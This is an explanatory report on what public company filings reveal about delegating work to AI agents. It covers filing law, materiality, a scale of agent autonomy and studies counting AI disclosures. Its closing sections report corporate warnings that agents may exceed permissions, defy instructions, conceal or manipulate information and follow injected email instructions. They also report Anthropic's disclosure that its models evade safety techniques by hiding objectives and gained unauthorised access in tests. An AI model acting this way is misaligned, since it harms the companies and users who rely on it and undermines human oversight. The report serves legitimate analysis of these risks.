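# What public company filings reveal about delegating operations to AI agents

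## What must public companies file, and what counts as delegating work to an AI agent?

A public company is one whose shares or bonds the public can buy, usually on a stock exchange. In return for access to investors' money, it must regularly report on its business, its finances and the risks it faces. In the United States, companies file most of these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, and anyone can read them for free in its online database, EDGAR. Companies and their officers can face lawsuits and penalties over false statements in these reports, so lawyers tend to review the wording closely.

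Many public companies now hand work to AI agents, software that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each step. Outsiders can rarely see how much authority a company gives such software. Filings are one of the few places where a company is legally accountable for what it tells outsiders.

### The documents

The most important filing is the annual report on Form 10-K. The company writes it on topics set by the SEC, whose staff reviews the reports but does not vouch for their accuracy, according to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. Three sections matter most for AI agents. The business section describes the company's products, markets and operations. The "risk factors" section lists the most significant risks, generally in order of importance. In "management's discussion and analysis", executives explain the year's results in their own words and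 may add what they are doing about the main risks. According to the SEC, companies tend to use the risk factors section to describe risks, not how they address them. That section may therefore warn about AI agents without describing the company's controls on them.

The chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify the 10-K. Congress created that duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the same act, they must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, as the SEC noted when it wrote the rules. A majority of the current directors must also sign the report, according to SEC staff guidance (2017).

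After each of the first three quarters, the company files a shorter update, Form 10-Q, which the same two officers certify. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies replace the quarterly reports with one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S. This was still a proposal in late November, when Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits. The longer gap between reports could matter for a fast-moving subject like AI agents. If a company reporting semiannually filed its 10-K in February and gave an agent new powers in March, its next routine report would come around August instead of May.

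The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains that a company must file Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days, after certain events, such as when it signs a major contract outside the ordinary course of business or a director leaves. The form also has an "other events" item, where a company may report anything it thinks important.

Before the annual meeting, shareholders receive a proxy statement, so called because most of them vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes. It lists the board candidates and top executives' pay. Under Item 407 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, available in full in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the company must also disclose the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk. The rule doesn't specify which risks to discuss, so a company mentions AI agents only if it thinks they belong there.

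Boards do much of their work in committees, and a committee's charter is its written mandate. *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a guide from the law firm Weil, sets out the committee rules of the two main US exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires an audit committee, a compensation committee and a nominating committee. Nasdaq requires the first two but lets a majority of the independent directors choose board nominees without a committee. On the NYSE, the audit committee's charter must cover the integrity of the financial statements, compliance with the law, and the work of the auditors. Neither exchange requires a technology committee, so when a charter mentions AI agents, the board has usually chosen to include them.

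A company that sells securities to the public must issue a prospectus, which in the US forms part of a registration statement such as Form S-1. The prospectus contains much of the same information as a 10-K, plus the terms of the offer. For a company going public, it is often the first full account of the business that outsiders see.

Companies listed on the European Union's regulated markets publish an annual financial report within four months of the end of their financial year. It contains audited accounts, a management report that describes the principal risks, and a statement in which the people responsible at the company vouch for both.

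### Filed, furnished or posted

The legal weight of these documents depends largely on whether the company "files" them with the SEC, merely "furnishes" them, or posts them on its own website.

| Document | Where the company puts it | Main legal exposure for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K and 10-Q | Filed with the SEC | Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act; general anti-fraud rule |
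| 8-K | Filed, though the company only furnishes some items | The same for filed items; anti-fraud rule for furnished ones |
| Proxy statement | Filed, apart from certain committee reports | Rule 14a-9, which bars misleading proxy statements; anti-fraud rule |
| US prospectus | Filed as part of a registration statement | Section 11 of the Securities Act |
| Committee charter | Usually on the company's website only | Anti-fraud rule, at most |
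| EU annual financial report | Published and stored in an official national archive | National law of the member state |

Under Section 18 (U.S. Code, *Liability for misleading statements*, 2023), investors can sue anyone who made a false or misleading statement about a material fact in a filed document, if they relied on the statement and lost money trading at a price it affected. A defendant who acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false or misleading is not liable. Section 18 does not cover furnished information, although other liability provisions of the same Act still do (Securities Law Blog, 2023). The same document can contain both filed and unfiled material. For example, the compensation committee's report is part of the proxy statement, but under Item 407 it does not count as filed unless the company chooses to treat it that way.

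Companies face the greatest legal liability for what they say in the prospectus. Under Section 11, buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Its directors and the underwriting banks can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

Most companies post their board committee charters online instead of filing them with the SEC. The NYSE requires listed companies to post the charters of their audit, compensation and nominating committees on their websites, according to an SEC notice on the exchange's governance standards (SEC, 2009). Under Item 407, a company that does not post one of these charters must attach a copy to its proxy statement at least once every three fiscal years. A company that does post them can replace the text without filing the new version, and EDGAR holds no dated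 copy of the old one. This makes it harder to establish later what a committee had agreed to oversee when something went wrong.

### Materiality

Most of these liabilities apply only to "material" facts. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and had placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies issued a proxy statement asking TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. It disclosed the stake and the nominees but left out, among other things, that National's president chaired TSC's board. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued. An appeals court sided with Northway on the omissions, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" find it important.

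The Supreme Court considered this standard far too low. It held that an omitted fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable ..." when voting. This means a reasonable investor would likely have viewed the fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available." The Court declined to rule that the omission about the chairman was material as a matter of law, because shareholders could already see that National had influence over TSC. If the companies had hidden the 34% stake and the five nominees, the Court added, the statement would clearly have been misleading.

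The higher bar was meant to keep managers from protecting themselves against lawsuits by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Half a century later, SEC chair Paul Atkins borrowed the image in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) when he ordered a review of the disclosure rules. *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come largely from finance, business and law, reports that companies listed an average of nearly 32 risk factors in 2023 and attributes much of the padding to fear of litigation. A warning about AI agents may therefore be one item in a long list.

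The Court has since applied the same test to securities fraud claims. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), as the law firm Proskauer summarises it, the justices rejected a drug maker's proposal for a fixed rule that reports of side effects counted only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. By the same reasoning, a company could not use a single number, such as the share of spending that passes through its AI agents, to settle whether those agents are material.

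A company that never mentions AI agents in its filings may have none, or it may have thousands and consider them unimportant to investors. Materiality means importance to investors, and events that matter little to them can badly harm other people. If an agent wrongly withholds payment from a small supplier for three months, the supplier may go bankrupt, but the sum would be too small to notice in the accounts of a company with billions in revenue.

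### What an AI agent is, and how much it may do

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in business. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, complains that organisations deploy systems with very different degrees of autonomy but have no shared vocabulary for the differences. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents broadly, as software systems that include at least one AI model and take actions in an environment. Singapore's government published a governance framework for agents in 2026. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, adds that agents plan with some independence and act over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set, which is what most people have in mind.

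In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over several steps without a person directing each one. For example, a system that reads an invoice, looks up the order, emails the supplier about a discrepancy and then sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers employees' questions about late invoices is not. Delegation means giving an agent authority to take actions that bind or affect the company, such as changing code, sending messages or placing orders. These actions can realistically include making payments, which Fintech News Singapore lists, along with updating databases and processing transactions, among the tasks the Singapore framework covers.

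Companies choose how much work to delegate to an AI agent, and the agent's capabilities don't determine that choice. Feng and colleagues make this point by separating autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, from the range of things it can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may stop regularly to ask for instructions. They sort agents by the user's role, from "operator", who does most of the planning, through "collaborator", "consultant" and "approver" to "observer".

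A coarser scale is enough for reading company filings. It classifies an agent, such as one that handles supplier invoices, by when a person can stop its actions.

1. **It suggests.** The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and recommends whether to pay. An employee decides and makes the payment in the bank's system.
2. **It acts after approval.** The agent prepares the payment. Once an employee has approved that particular payment, the agent sends it.
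3. **It acts within limits.** The agent pays invoices of up to $10,000 from suppliers on an approved list without asking anyone. It passes everything else to an employee.
4. **It acts with review only afterwards.** The agent pays all invoices. An employee checks a sample at the end of the month.

Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing fake invoice for $60,000 and the agent accepts it as genuine. At level 1 or 2, the company pays only if an employee is fooled too. At level 3, an invoice this large goes to a person, but seven fake invoices for $8,500 each might be paid without review if the fraudster has taken over an approved supplier's account. At level 4, the company discovers the fraud weeks later if the invoice is in the sample.

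Level 1 is barely delegation, since the agent only advises. The software gains discretion over the company's money at level 3. Companies can also mix levels within one task. In the example, an agent with a $10,000 limit may work at level 2 for larger amounts. Much of the governance advice concerns the middle of the scale. Under the Singapore framework, FutureCIO reports, organisations should limit agents' powers and define checkpoints at which a human must give approval.

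The level of delegation a company reports may differ from the level in practice. Fintech News Singapore mentions automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable. A clerk who approves 400 payments a day and hasn't found a mistake in months may be approving them without looking. The company could truthfully write that an employee approves every payment, but in practice its agent would be working close to level 4.

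### Descriptions, warnings and commitments

Companies can write about the same invoice agent in quite different ways, and the differences matter when something goes wrong. Here are three invented sentences:

- A **description** tells readers what the company does: "We use AI agents to process supplier invoices."
- A **warning** tells them what could go wrong: "AI agents that we use may make erroneous payments, which could harm our financial results."
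- A **commitment** is specific enough for someone to check: "No AI agent may pay an invoice above $10,000 without an employee's approval."

If the company's agent pays a fake $60,000 invoice on its own, the description is still true and the warning seems correct, but the commitment has been broken. The warning is also unclear about whether erroneous payments have already happened, because "may" could refer to a remote possibility or to losses from last month.

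A statement counts as a commitment if an auditor or a court could test it, whether or not it uses the word "commit". "We are committed to the responsible use of AI agents" fails that test. "The committee shall review the company's use of AI agents at least once a year" passes, since minutes would show whether the review took place. Sentences about "human oversight" are harder to classify. The phrase fits every level of the scale, because an employee who approves each payment oversees the agent, and so does one who samples payments at the end of the month. Such a sentence is at best a description unless it says who can stop what, and when.

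Companies often combine these types of statement in one sentence: "Although our employees approve all payments above $10,000, our AI agents may make errors that these controls do not detect." The first clause is a commitment about present practice, even if it appears in the risk factors, and the second is a warning. It makes sense to classify each clause separately, whichever part of the filing it comes from.

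## How many companies mention AI agents, and how specific are they?

Classifying filings clause by clause is practical for one company but not for thousands, so researchers who study the whole market search filings for keywords or have a language model label the passages that mention AI. They found that warnings about AI went from rare to common within a few years. There is much less evidence on AI agents, because most of the studies didn't count them separately from other kinds of AI.

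### Warnings about AI in US filings

In the broadest US count, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reporting year 2020 to 43% in 2024. The share that mentioned AI anywhere in the 10-K rose from 13% to 51%.

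Mentions in the business section grew more slowly, from 12% of companies to nearly 25%. By 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business section, and only 7% did the reverse. Some of these warnings are about other people's AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that cyberattackers were becoming more sophisticated, partly through AI, but investors can't learn from that warning whether or how the company uses AI.

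The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a release from The Conference Board, a business think tank. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 58%. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a similar upturn after 2023 among large European companies.

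In *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two analysts at the consultancy Brattle Group counted any mention of AI, not only warnings. They found that 55 S&P 500 companies used at least one of ten AI terms in their 10-K for fiscal year 2019, and 444 did for 2024. The terms appeared mainly in the business section until 2022, but by 2024 most of the discussion was in the risk factors.

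These figures don't measure whether the warnings contain useful detail. To find out, the Maastricht team read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 reports of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI, and only as a risk. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. No company in the sample discussed multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another.

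The team found boilerplate in all three groups but did not measure how much. Meta, for example, warned that it could not promise AI would benefit its business. A few companies were more candid. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an asset manager, told investors that it could not fully validate how AI tools turn inputs into outputs.

### Grading the warnings: the UK study

Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to measure this vagueness in *The AI Risk Observatory*. They collected 9,821 annual reports published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 listed companies incorporated in the UK. UK law requires these reports to describe the company's principal risks. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

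A keyword filter first pulled out 24,189 passages that seemed to mention AI. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then classified them in two stages:

1. **What kind of mention is it?** The model labels each passage as adoption (the company uses AI now), risk, vendor (the passage identifies who supplies the AI), harm (AI has already caused damage) or general. A passage can get several labels. False hits, such as "ML" for megalitres in a water company's report, get the label "none".
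2. **What exactly does it describe, and in how much detail?** The model takes the adoption, risk and vendor passages, sorts them into finer categories, such as ten types of risk, and grades their substance.

The researchers grade passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A *boilerplate* passage could appear unchanged in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A *moderate* passage names a specific area of risk but gives no mechanism or remedy, as in "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations". A *substantive* passage describes a specific mechanism and adds concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In their example, a company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

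In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI as a risk. Of these, only 67 (10.4%) received the top grade, while 78.5% were moderate and 11% were boilerplate. The 67 top-graded reports made up 4.3% of all reports.

The low boilerplate figure seems to conflict with the Maastricht findings on US filings, but it depends heavily on how boilerplate is defined. Almost any company could use the "moderate" sentence about regulation unchanged, so a stricter reader might call nearly nine in ten of these reports boilerplate.

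The 4.3%, on the other hand, may understate how many reports contain at least one substantive passage about AI risk. Each report gets the grade that most of its passages received, with ties going to the higher grade, so a report with three vague warnings and one precise account of a payment limit counts as moderate. Yet one precise sentence can be enough to hold a company to what it said.

Jaworski and Sutton suggest four possible reasons why so few warnings are specific: annual reports may favour hedged language by nature, companies' AI governance may still be immature, some companies may only want to signal awareness, and details may create legal liability. Their data count somewhat against the first reason. In 2025, 33.8% of the reports that described AI in use were substantive on that subject, three times the share for risk, so companies can be concrete about AI in an annual report. The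 comparison is rough because it is easier to name a system when describing a product than when describing a danger.

Among reports that warn about AI risk, the share with a substantive warning has stayed near 10% since 2023. If immature governance were the main problem, that share should have risen as companies gained experience. But hundreds of reports mentioned AI risk for the first time in those years, and if most of their warnings were vague, they could have kept the share flat even as other companies' warnings became more specific.

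### How far to trust the classifier

To test the classifier, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports. For risk, 82% of the model's labels were correct (precision), and the model found 97% of the true cases (recall). For adoption, recall was also 97%, but precision was only 57%. The model applied the adoption label to roughly 250 passages, and only about 143 of those labels were correct.

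Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers rechecked only the cases where the person and the model disagreed and chose the label they judged correct, so any mistakes the two shared remained. The researchers also report no accuracy figure for the three grades of substance, on which the 4.3% depends, and call the grades an approximate indicator.

The second stage also has an "agentic" category, for AI that carries out tasks and takes actions with limited human oversight. The model is instructed to exclude AI that only helps a person decide. The category would therefore include an agent that pays small invoices on its own, but not one that only recommends payments. An agent that needs an employee's approval before it pays is a borderline case.

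The pipeline gave every adoption passage an agentic score, but Jaworski and Sutton did not analyse these scores because they had not checked the model's precision on such a rare category. This was probably wise, since the model's labels for types of AI had an average overlap of only 0.41 with the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. (If the person marks "language model" and the classifier marks "language model" and "agentic", they share one label out of two, and the overlap is 0.5.) The test passages came from reports published in 2023 and 2024, when there were few agents to find. The instructions are also inconsistent, because one rule gives AI copilots an agentic score of zero, but an example gives a company that has installed Microsoft Copilot a score of one. The labelled passages are public, so other researchers could check the agentic ones by hand.

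### How much of the text describes AI in use

A company that delegates work to agents must be using AI, so the number of mentions that describe current use matters. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined 33,064 filings (10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks) by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. It classified a passage as "operational" only if the passage said that the company itself was using a particular AI technology for a particular purpose or had already put it in place, which excluded plans and pilots.

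Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, AI passages per filing grew 6.3-fold while operational passages grew 3.3-fold, so the operational share fell from about 26% to 13%. In the later period, the average 10-K contained 8.4 passages about AI, of which 1.3 described current use.

The shares of plans and pilots stayed flat or fell. Almost all the relative growth was in a broad category of general or unclear statements. This category includes warnings about risk, which may be informative, so the statements aren't necessarily padding. However, in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT launched, the number of AI passages per filing rose by about 60%, while reports of actual use did not begin to rise until a year later.

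Karasan used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had 1,000 of its answers checked. The model had missed almost half of the operational passages, so Karasan used the checked sample to correct the totals, which raised the overall operational share from 11.6% to 16.5%. The share fell by about half between the two periods with or without the correction.

### Counting mentions of agents

The most direct count of agent mentions comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether companies more exposed to AI agents advertise fewer jobs. The study built its measure of each company's exposure from share prices.

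They started with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). If a model's response ends with a call to an outside tool, for example to run code or query a database, its tokens count as "agentic". The researchers calculated how fast the total number of agentic tokens grew each week. For each company, they then estimated this equation over 26 weeks:

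*share's excess return = constant + β × growth in agentic tokens + γ × market's excess return + error*

The β is the company's "agentic beta". A positive β means that in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly, the company's shares tended to do better than the market alone would predict. The β therefore reflects how investors react to agents, which may have little to do with whether the company uses any. For example, a software vendor could have a high β because investors expect it to sell agents.

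To test the measure, Borri and colleagues checked whether companies with higher betas later wrote more about agents. They searched the business section and management's discussion in 10-Ks and 10-Qs for sentences with terms such as "agentic", "AI agent" or "autonomous agent". They excluded forward-looking statements, risk language and boilerplate.

Such sentences were rare. For a company and month picked at random from the paper's data, the chance that the company used an agent term in these sections over the next six months is 5.5%, and the chance that it mentioned using or adopting any kind of AI is 26.9%. These filings date from about mid-2025 onwards, because the data on agentic tokens begin in January 2025 and calculating the betas requires at least 18 weeks of data.

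A company's beta weakly predicts whether it mentions AI agents. A company whose beta is one standard deviation above average has about a 6.9% chance of a mention instead of 5.5%, a difference of 1.39 percentage points. The result is significant at the 1% level and holds after controlling for exposure to AI in general. Higher-beta companies also increased their mentions more from one year to the next, so the result isn't due only to companies that had always talked about agents.

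Yet the whole regression, including the differences between months, explains less than 1% of the variation in which companies mention agents. The beta can show a small average difference between large groups of companies, but it is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular company will mention agents in its next 10-K.

Executives seem to talk about agents much more than their companies write about them in filings. The researchers ran the same test on managers' remarks in earnings calls, where they discuss results with analysts. There, an increase of 1.46 percentage points was only about 7% of the average, which implies that managers mentioned agents in roughly one case in five, almost four times the rate in the filings. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the filing count covers only two sections, but executives also speak more freely when answering questions than lawyers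 do when writing filings.

The 5.5% figure leaves out the risk factors, where most discussion of AI now appears, so it misses companies that mention agents only as a risk. It also includes companies that mention agents because they sell them, so it does not measure the share of companies that have delegated work to agents.

### Why the counts disagree

| Source | Companies | What counts | Period | Result |
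|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | S&P 500 | Any of ten AI terms in the 10-K | Fiscal 2024 | 444 companies (about 89%) |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a risk | Data to December 2025 | 83% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All 10-K filers | AI term anywhere in the 10-K | Reporting year 2024 | 51% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All 10-K filers | AI term in the risk factors | Reporting year 2024 | 43% |
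| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies | AI described as a source of risk | Published 2025 | 41% of reports |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies | The same, graded substantive | Published 2025 | 4% of reports |
| Borri and colleagues | US listed companies that advertise jobs regularly | Agent term in the business section or management's discussion | From about mid-2025 | 5.5% of company-months |

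Much of the spread comes from differences in which companies the studies cover. In the UK study, 68.6% of reports from FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the London market, mentioned AI as a risk in 2025, compared with 6.4% on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. A study of the S&P 500 will therefore find AI warnings in a far larger share of filings than a study of every company that files a 10-K.

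The figures also depend on the cutoff date for filings. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* put the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risks in 2025 at 72%, using 10-Ks available by mid-August. With data as of December, the share was 83%. The later count includes companies that file in the autumn, but it isn't clear that they account for the whole 11-point increase.

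The studies also differ in what they count as an AI risk. The Maastricht team counted any AI keyword in the risk factors section. When they read a sample of 495 sentences containing these keywords, about one in ten were headings or vague remarks that described no risk. The UK classifier was meant to count only passages that presented AI as the source of a possible harm. The Conference Board's definition of AI includes robotics and automation, CFO Brew notes, so a manufacturer's warning about its factory robots could count.

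Keyword lists are especially unreliable for counting mentions of AI agents. The Maastricht and Brattle lists contain no agent terms. A search for "AI" might still catch a sentence about "AI agents", but would count it with all other mentions of AI, and neither list would match "our agentic workflows approve refunds". The UK filter includes "agentic" and "AI agent", but misses companies that write only of "intelligent systems".

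The accuracy of a keyword search depends on what it is meant to find. The Maastricht team checked 385 of their keyword matches and found that all but two were about AI. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026), a study of 6,934 US public companies, found that only 49% of matches led to a substantiated claim about the company's own AI. The rest included unrelated acronyms, vague statements and remarks about other organisations. The two results don't conflict, but the Maastricht result is not evidence that keywords measure adoption.

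Language models can tell these cases apart better than keyword searches can, but they still make mistakes. The model in the UK study labeled too many passages as describing current use, while the one in Karasan's study labeled too few. The studies also defined adoption slightly differently, since the UK study counted pilot projects and Karasan's did not. Without a sample checked by people, readers could not tell whether either count was too high or too low.

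### What a count cannot show about actual use

The number of times a company mentions AI agents doesn't show how much authority it has given them. "We use AI agents to process supplier invoices" counts as one mention whether the agents only recommend payments or send the money unsupervised. The count also doesn't show how many agents a company uses, because a filing may describe one agent in five passages or hundreds in a single sentence.

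The number of companies that mention AI agents can also change when the software they use does not. A company that has used the same software since 2022 will look like a new adopter if it renames it from "intelligent automation" to "agentic AI" in its next 10-K. Leaving AI out of a report's listed risks is also weak evidence that a company considers it immaterial. Jaworski and Sutton point out that some of the 58.8% of UK reports that did not mention AI as a risk in 2025 may come from companies that failed to recognise the risk or chose not to disclose it.

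In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) warns that different datasets capture different things, such as inventing AI versus using it, or real activity versus investors' perceptions, and can lead to different conclusions. Filings capture what a company chose to tell investors at the time of filing.

That time lag is a serious problem when a technology spreads this fast. On OpenRouter, the agentic share of all tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 44.8% in February 2026, when many companies file their 10-Ks, and to 76.8% by September 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not representative of listed companies, and a rising share of tokens does not mean that companies have given agents more authority. But if a company's use of agents grew at a similar pace, its 10-K would have been out of date within months.

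## What do companies warn that AI agents might do?

In its 10-K of 3 November 2026, Apple warned investors that AI agents could exceed their permissions, resist instructions and conceal what they had done. Counting keywords would not distinguish that warning from a sentence about chatbots that give wrong answers. Readers can learn more from a warning by checking which actions the company names, whose agents it means, whether it describes a possibility or something that has happened, which safeguards it mentions, and who it expects to bear the loss.

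### Apple's warning in 2025 and 2026

Apple already warned about AI in 2025, but mainly as a product feature that might malfunction or infringe someone's rights. In its *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), Apple said in a passage about design and manufacturing defects that AI features could expose users to "harmful, inaccurate or other negative content". It also described AI as a source of copyright and patent claims. Apple did not mention agents in its discussion of business risks that year.

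*Apple warns rogue AI agents could cause ‘unintended’ consequences for its business* (Herrera, 2026) describes a 2026 warning in which Apple wrote that agents "can take actions autonomously". The actions Apple listed were interacting with internal or external systems, running or changing code, sending communications, and completing transactions. It warned that agents could enter systems without authorisation, take actions that nobody had "directed, instructed or authorized", defy directions, or "conceal actions, hide, withhold or manipulate information".

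Apple wrote that agents "can" act on their own, which describes what the technology is able to do, and warned that they "may" misbehave. Investors can't tell from either statement whether Apple has given any agent the power to change the company's code or spend its money.

*Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apple's further warning that an early mistake can grow over a task with several steps. For example, an invoice agent that misreads a supplier's name may look up the wrong order, change the bank details to match and pay a stranger, although each step looks reasonable given the one before. Apple also said that malicious inputs could change an agent's behaviour, as when a fraudster hides an instruction in an email that the agent reads.

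Some actions, such as deleting data or completing a transaction, may be hard to undo, which affects how much a company can safely delegate. An employee who only checks a sample of payments at the end of the month may find an error too late to recover the money.

In 2025, Apple warned that human attackers use tools that help them "circumvent controls, avoid detection" and remove evidence. A year later, it used similar language about AI agents, warning that they might get around security measures and conceal their actions. Apple was now describing AI more like an untrustworthy employee than a faulty component. Herrera notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued for the same view, saying that companies should treat agents as potential insider risks and put the controls outside the AI model.

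Apple's warning covers its own agents and those of outside developers, which Apple said it may have limited ability to oversee. Investors can't tell whether Apple worries most about an assistant on a customer's iPhone, another developer's app on a customer's Mac, or a coding agent that its own engineers use. This matters because Apple decides what a coding agent may do to its software but leaves customers to decide what an assistant may do on their phones.

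According to EconoTimes, Apple presented all of this as possible and did not recount any incident involving an Apple agent. It is hard to tell from this whether any had occurred. In 2025 Apple introduced its risk factors with the caution that they "are not representations as to whether such matters have or have not occurred". But in the same section it also said that unauthorised access to confidential information does occur and that it experiences malicious attacks "on a regular basis", which shows that a company can report past events in its risk factors when it chooses to.

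In 2025 Apple told investors that it used multifactor authentication, monitored its systems for unusual activity and sometimes froze suspicious accounts. EconoTimes' account of Apple's warning about AI agents mentions no comparable safeguards. Apple discussed control mainly to warn that it may fall short, because agents can be hard to predict, test and audit. It did announce one safeguard elsewhere, telling developers in a 2 October update that Mac users would have to take a deliberate step before giving software access to their whole disk, including their mail and messages. It gave no date for the change.

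Apple was also vague about who would pay. EconoTimes' *Apple Lists Legal Liability Among AI Risks* (2026) notes that Apple named legal liability as a possible result of AI problems in general, but did not connect it to agents acting without authorisation. The warning does not indicate whether Apple, the agent's developer or the user should bear the cost if an agent on someone's Mac buys the wrong plane ticket. Apple has been clearer about older kinds of delegation. In 2025 it wrote that its contracts with manufacturing partners may provide for reimbursement, but that Apple "generally remains responsible to the consumer" for warranty service.

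### Alphabet and Anthropic: warnings based on observed behaviour

According to Herrera, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in a recent filing that it had seen unexpected behaviour while testing AI models, including agents acting outside their intended scope. Alphabet warned that this might eventually lead to "severe or catastrophic" incidents affecting security or society, and to human rights harms.

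Alphabet's statement about testing makes a factual claim about a past event but gives little detail. An agent acts outside its intended scope whether it opens a folder it shouldn't or breaks into another company's server, and Alphabet's wording would cover either. But Alphabet did acknowledge that the harm might fall on people who neither own its shares nor use its products.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its registration statement on 26 October 2026, ahead of its stock market debut. The company warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This warning is broader and less concrete than Apple's, since it doesn't specify any action. Risk factors take up 93 of the statement's 335 pages (28%), according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's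 risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warned that if those models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what Anthropic intended, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses "into the training of future models".

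Here Anthropic is writing as a deployer, a company that uses AI in its own operations, and it both describes the work it delegates and warns about it. If a model writes part of the test that its successor must pass, a flaw in the older model could make a flaw in the newer one harder to detect. Anthropic did not quantify the "large and growing share" or specify in this passage which changes a person must approve.

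Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards may be getting weaker. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that agents may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. At Anthropic, those reviewers may be checking software that will train the next model.

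Some of the events companies warn about have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also warned that a serious incident involving advanced AI, whether its own or another company's, could lead to a public backlash and new rules for the whole industry.

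Anthropic was more open than Apple about who pays. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that customers and users could bring claims against the company over the actions of rogue agents, under a legal framework that is still uncertain. The report is based on a prospectus that Reuters saw in September. Reuters notes that these agents can have deep access to customers' systems and run for days at a time. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, it is also uncertain whether contracts would protect Anthropic and who is responsible for what an agent does.

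Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. It listed this as a risk to itself, but if the insurers and Anthropic couldn't pay for all the damage, the people harmed would have to bear the rest of the loss.

### Companies that mainly use AI

Banks, retailers, insurers and manufacturers mostly buy their AI from other companies. The market-wide counts don't separate these companies' warnings about agents from those about AI in general. But law firms publish sample wording for their clients, which shows what a company might start from when drafting its own warnings.

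*The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories*, by the law firm Cooley, gives a sample sentence for each of seven types of risk. Two of the risks are that "the vendor's model is flawed" and that AI systems "may produce inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". The others are security breaches, new regulation, failed attempts to integrate AI, faster competitors and biased results.

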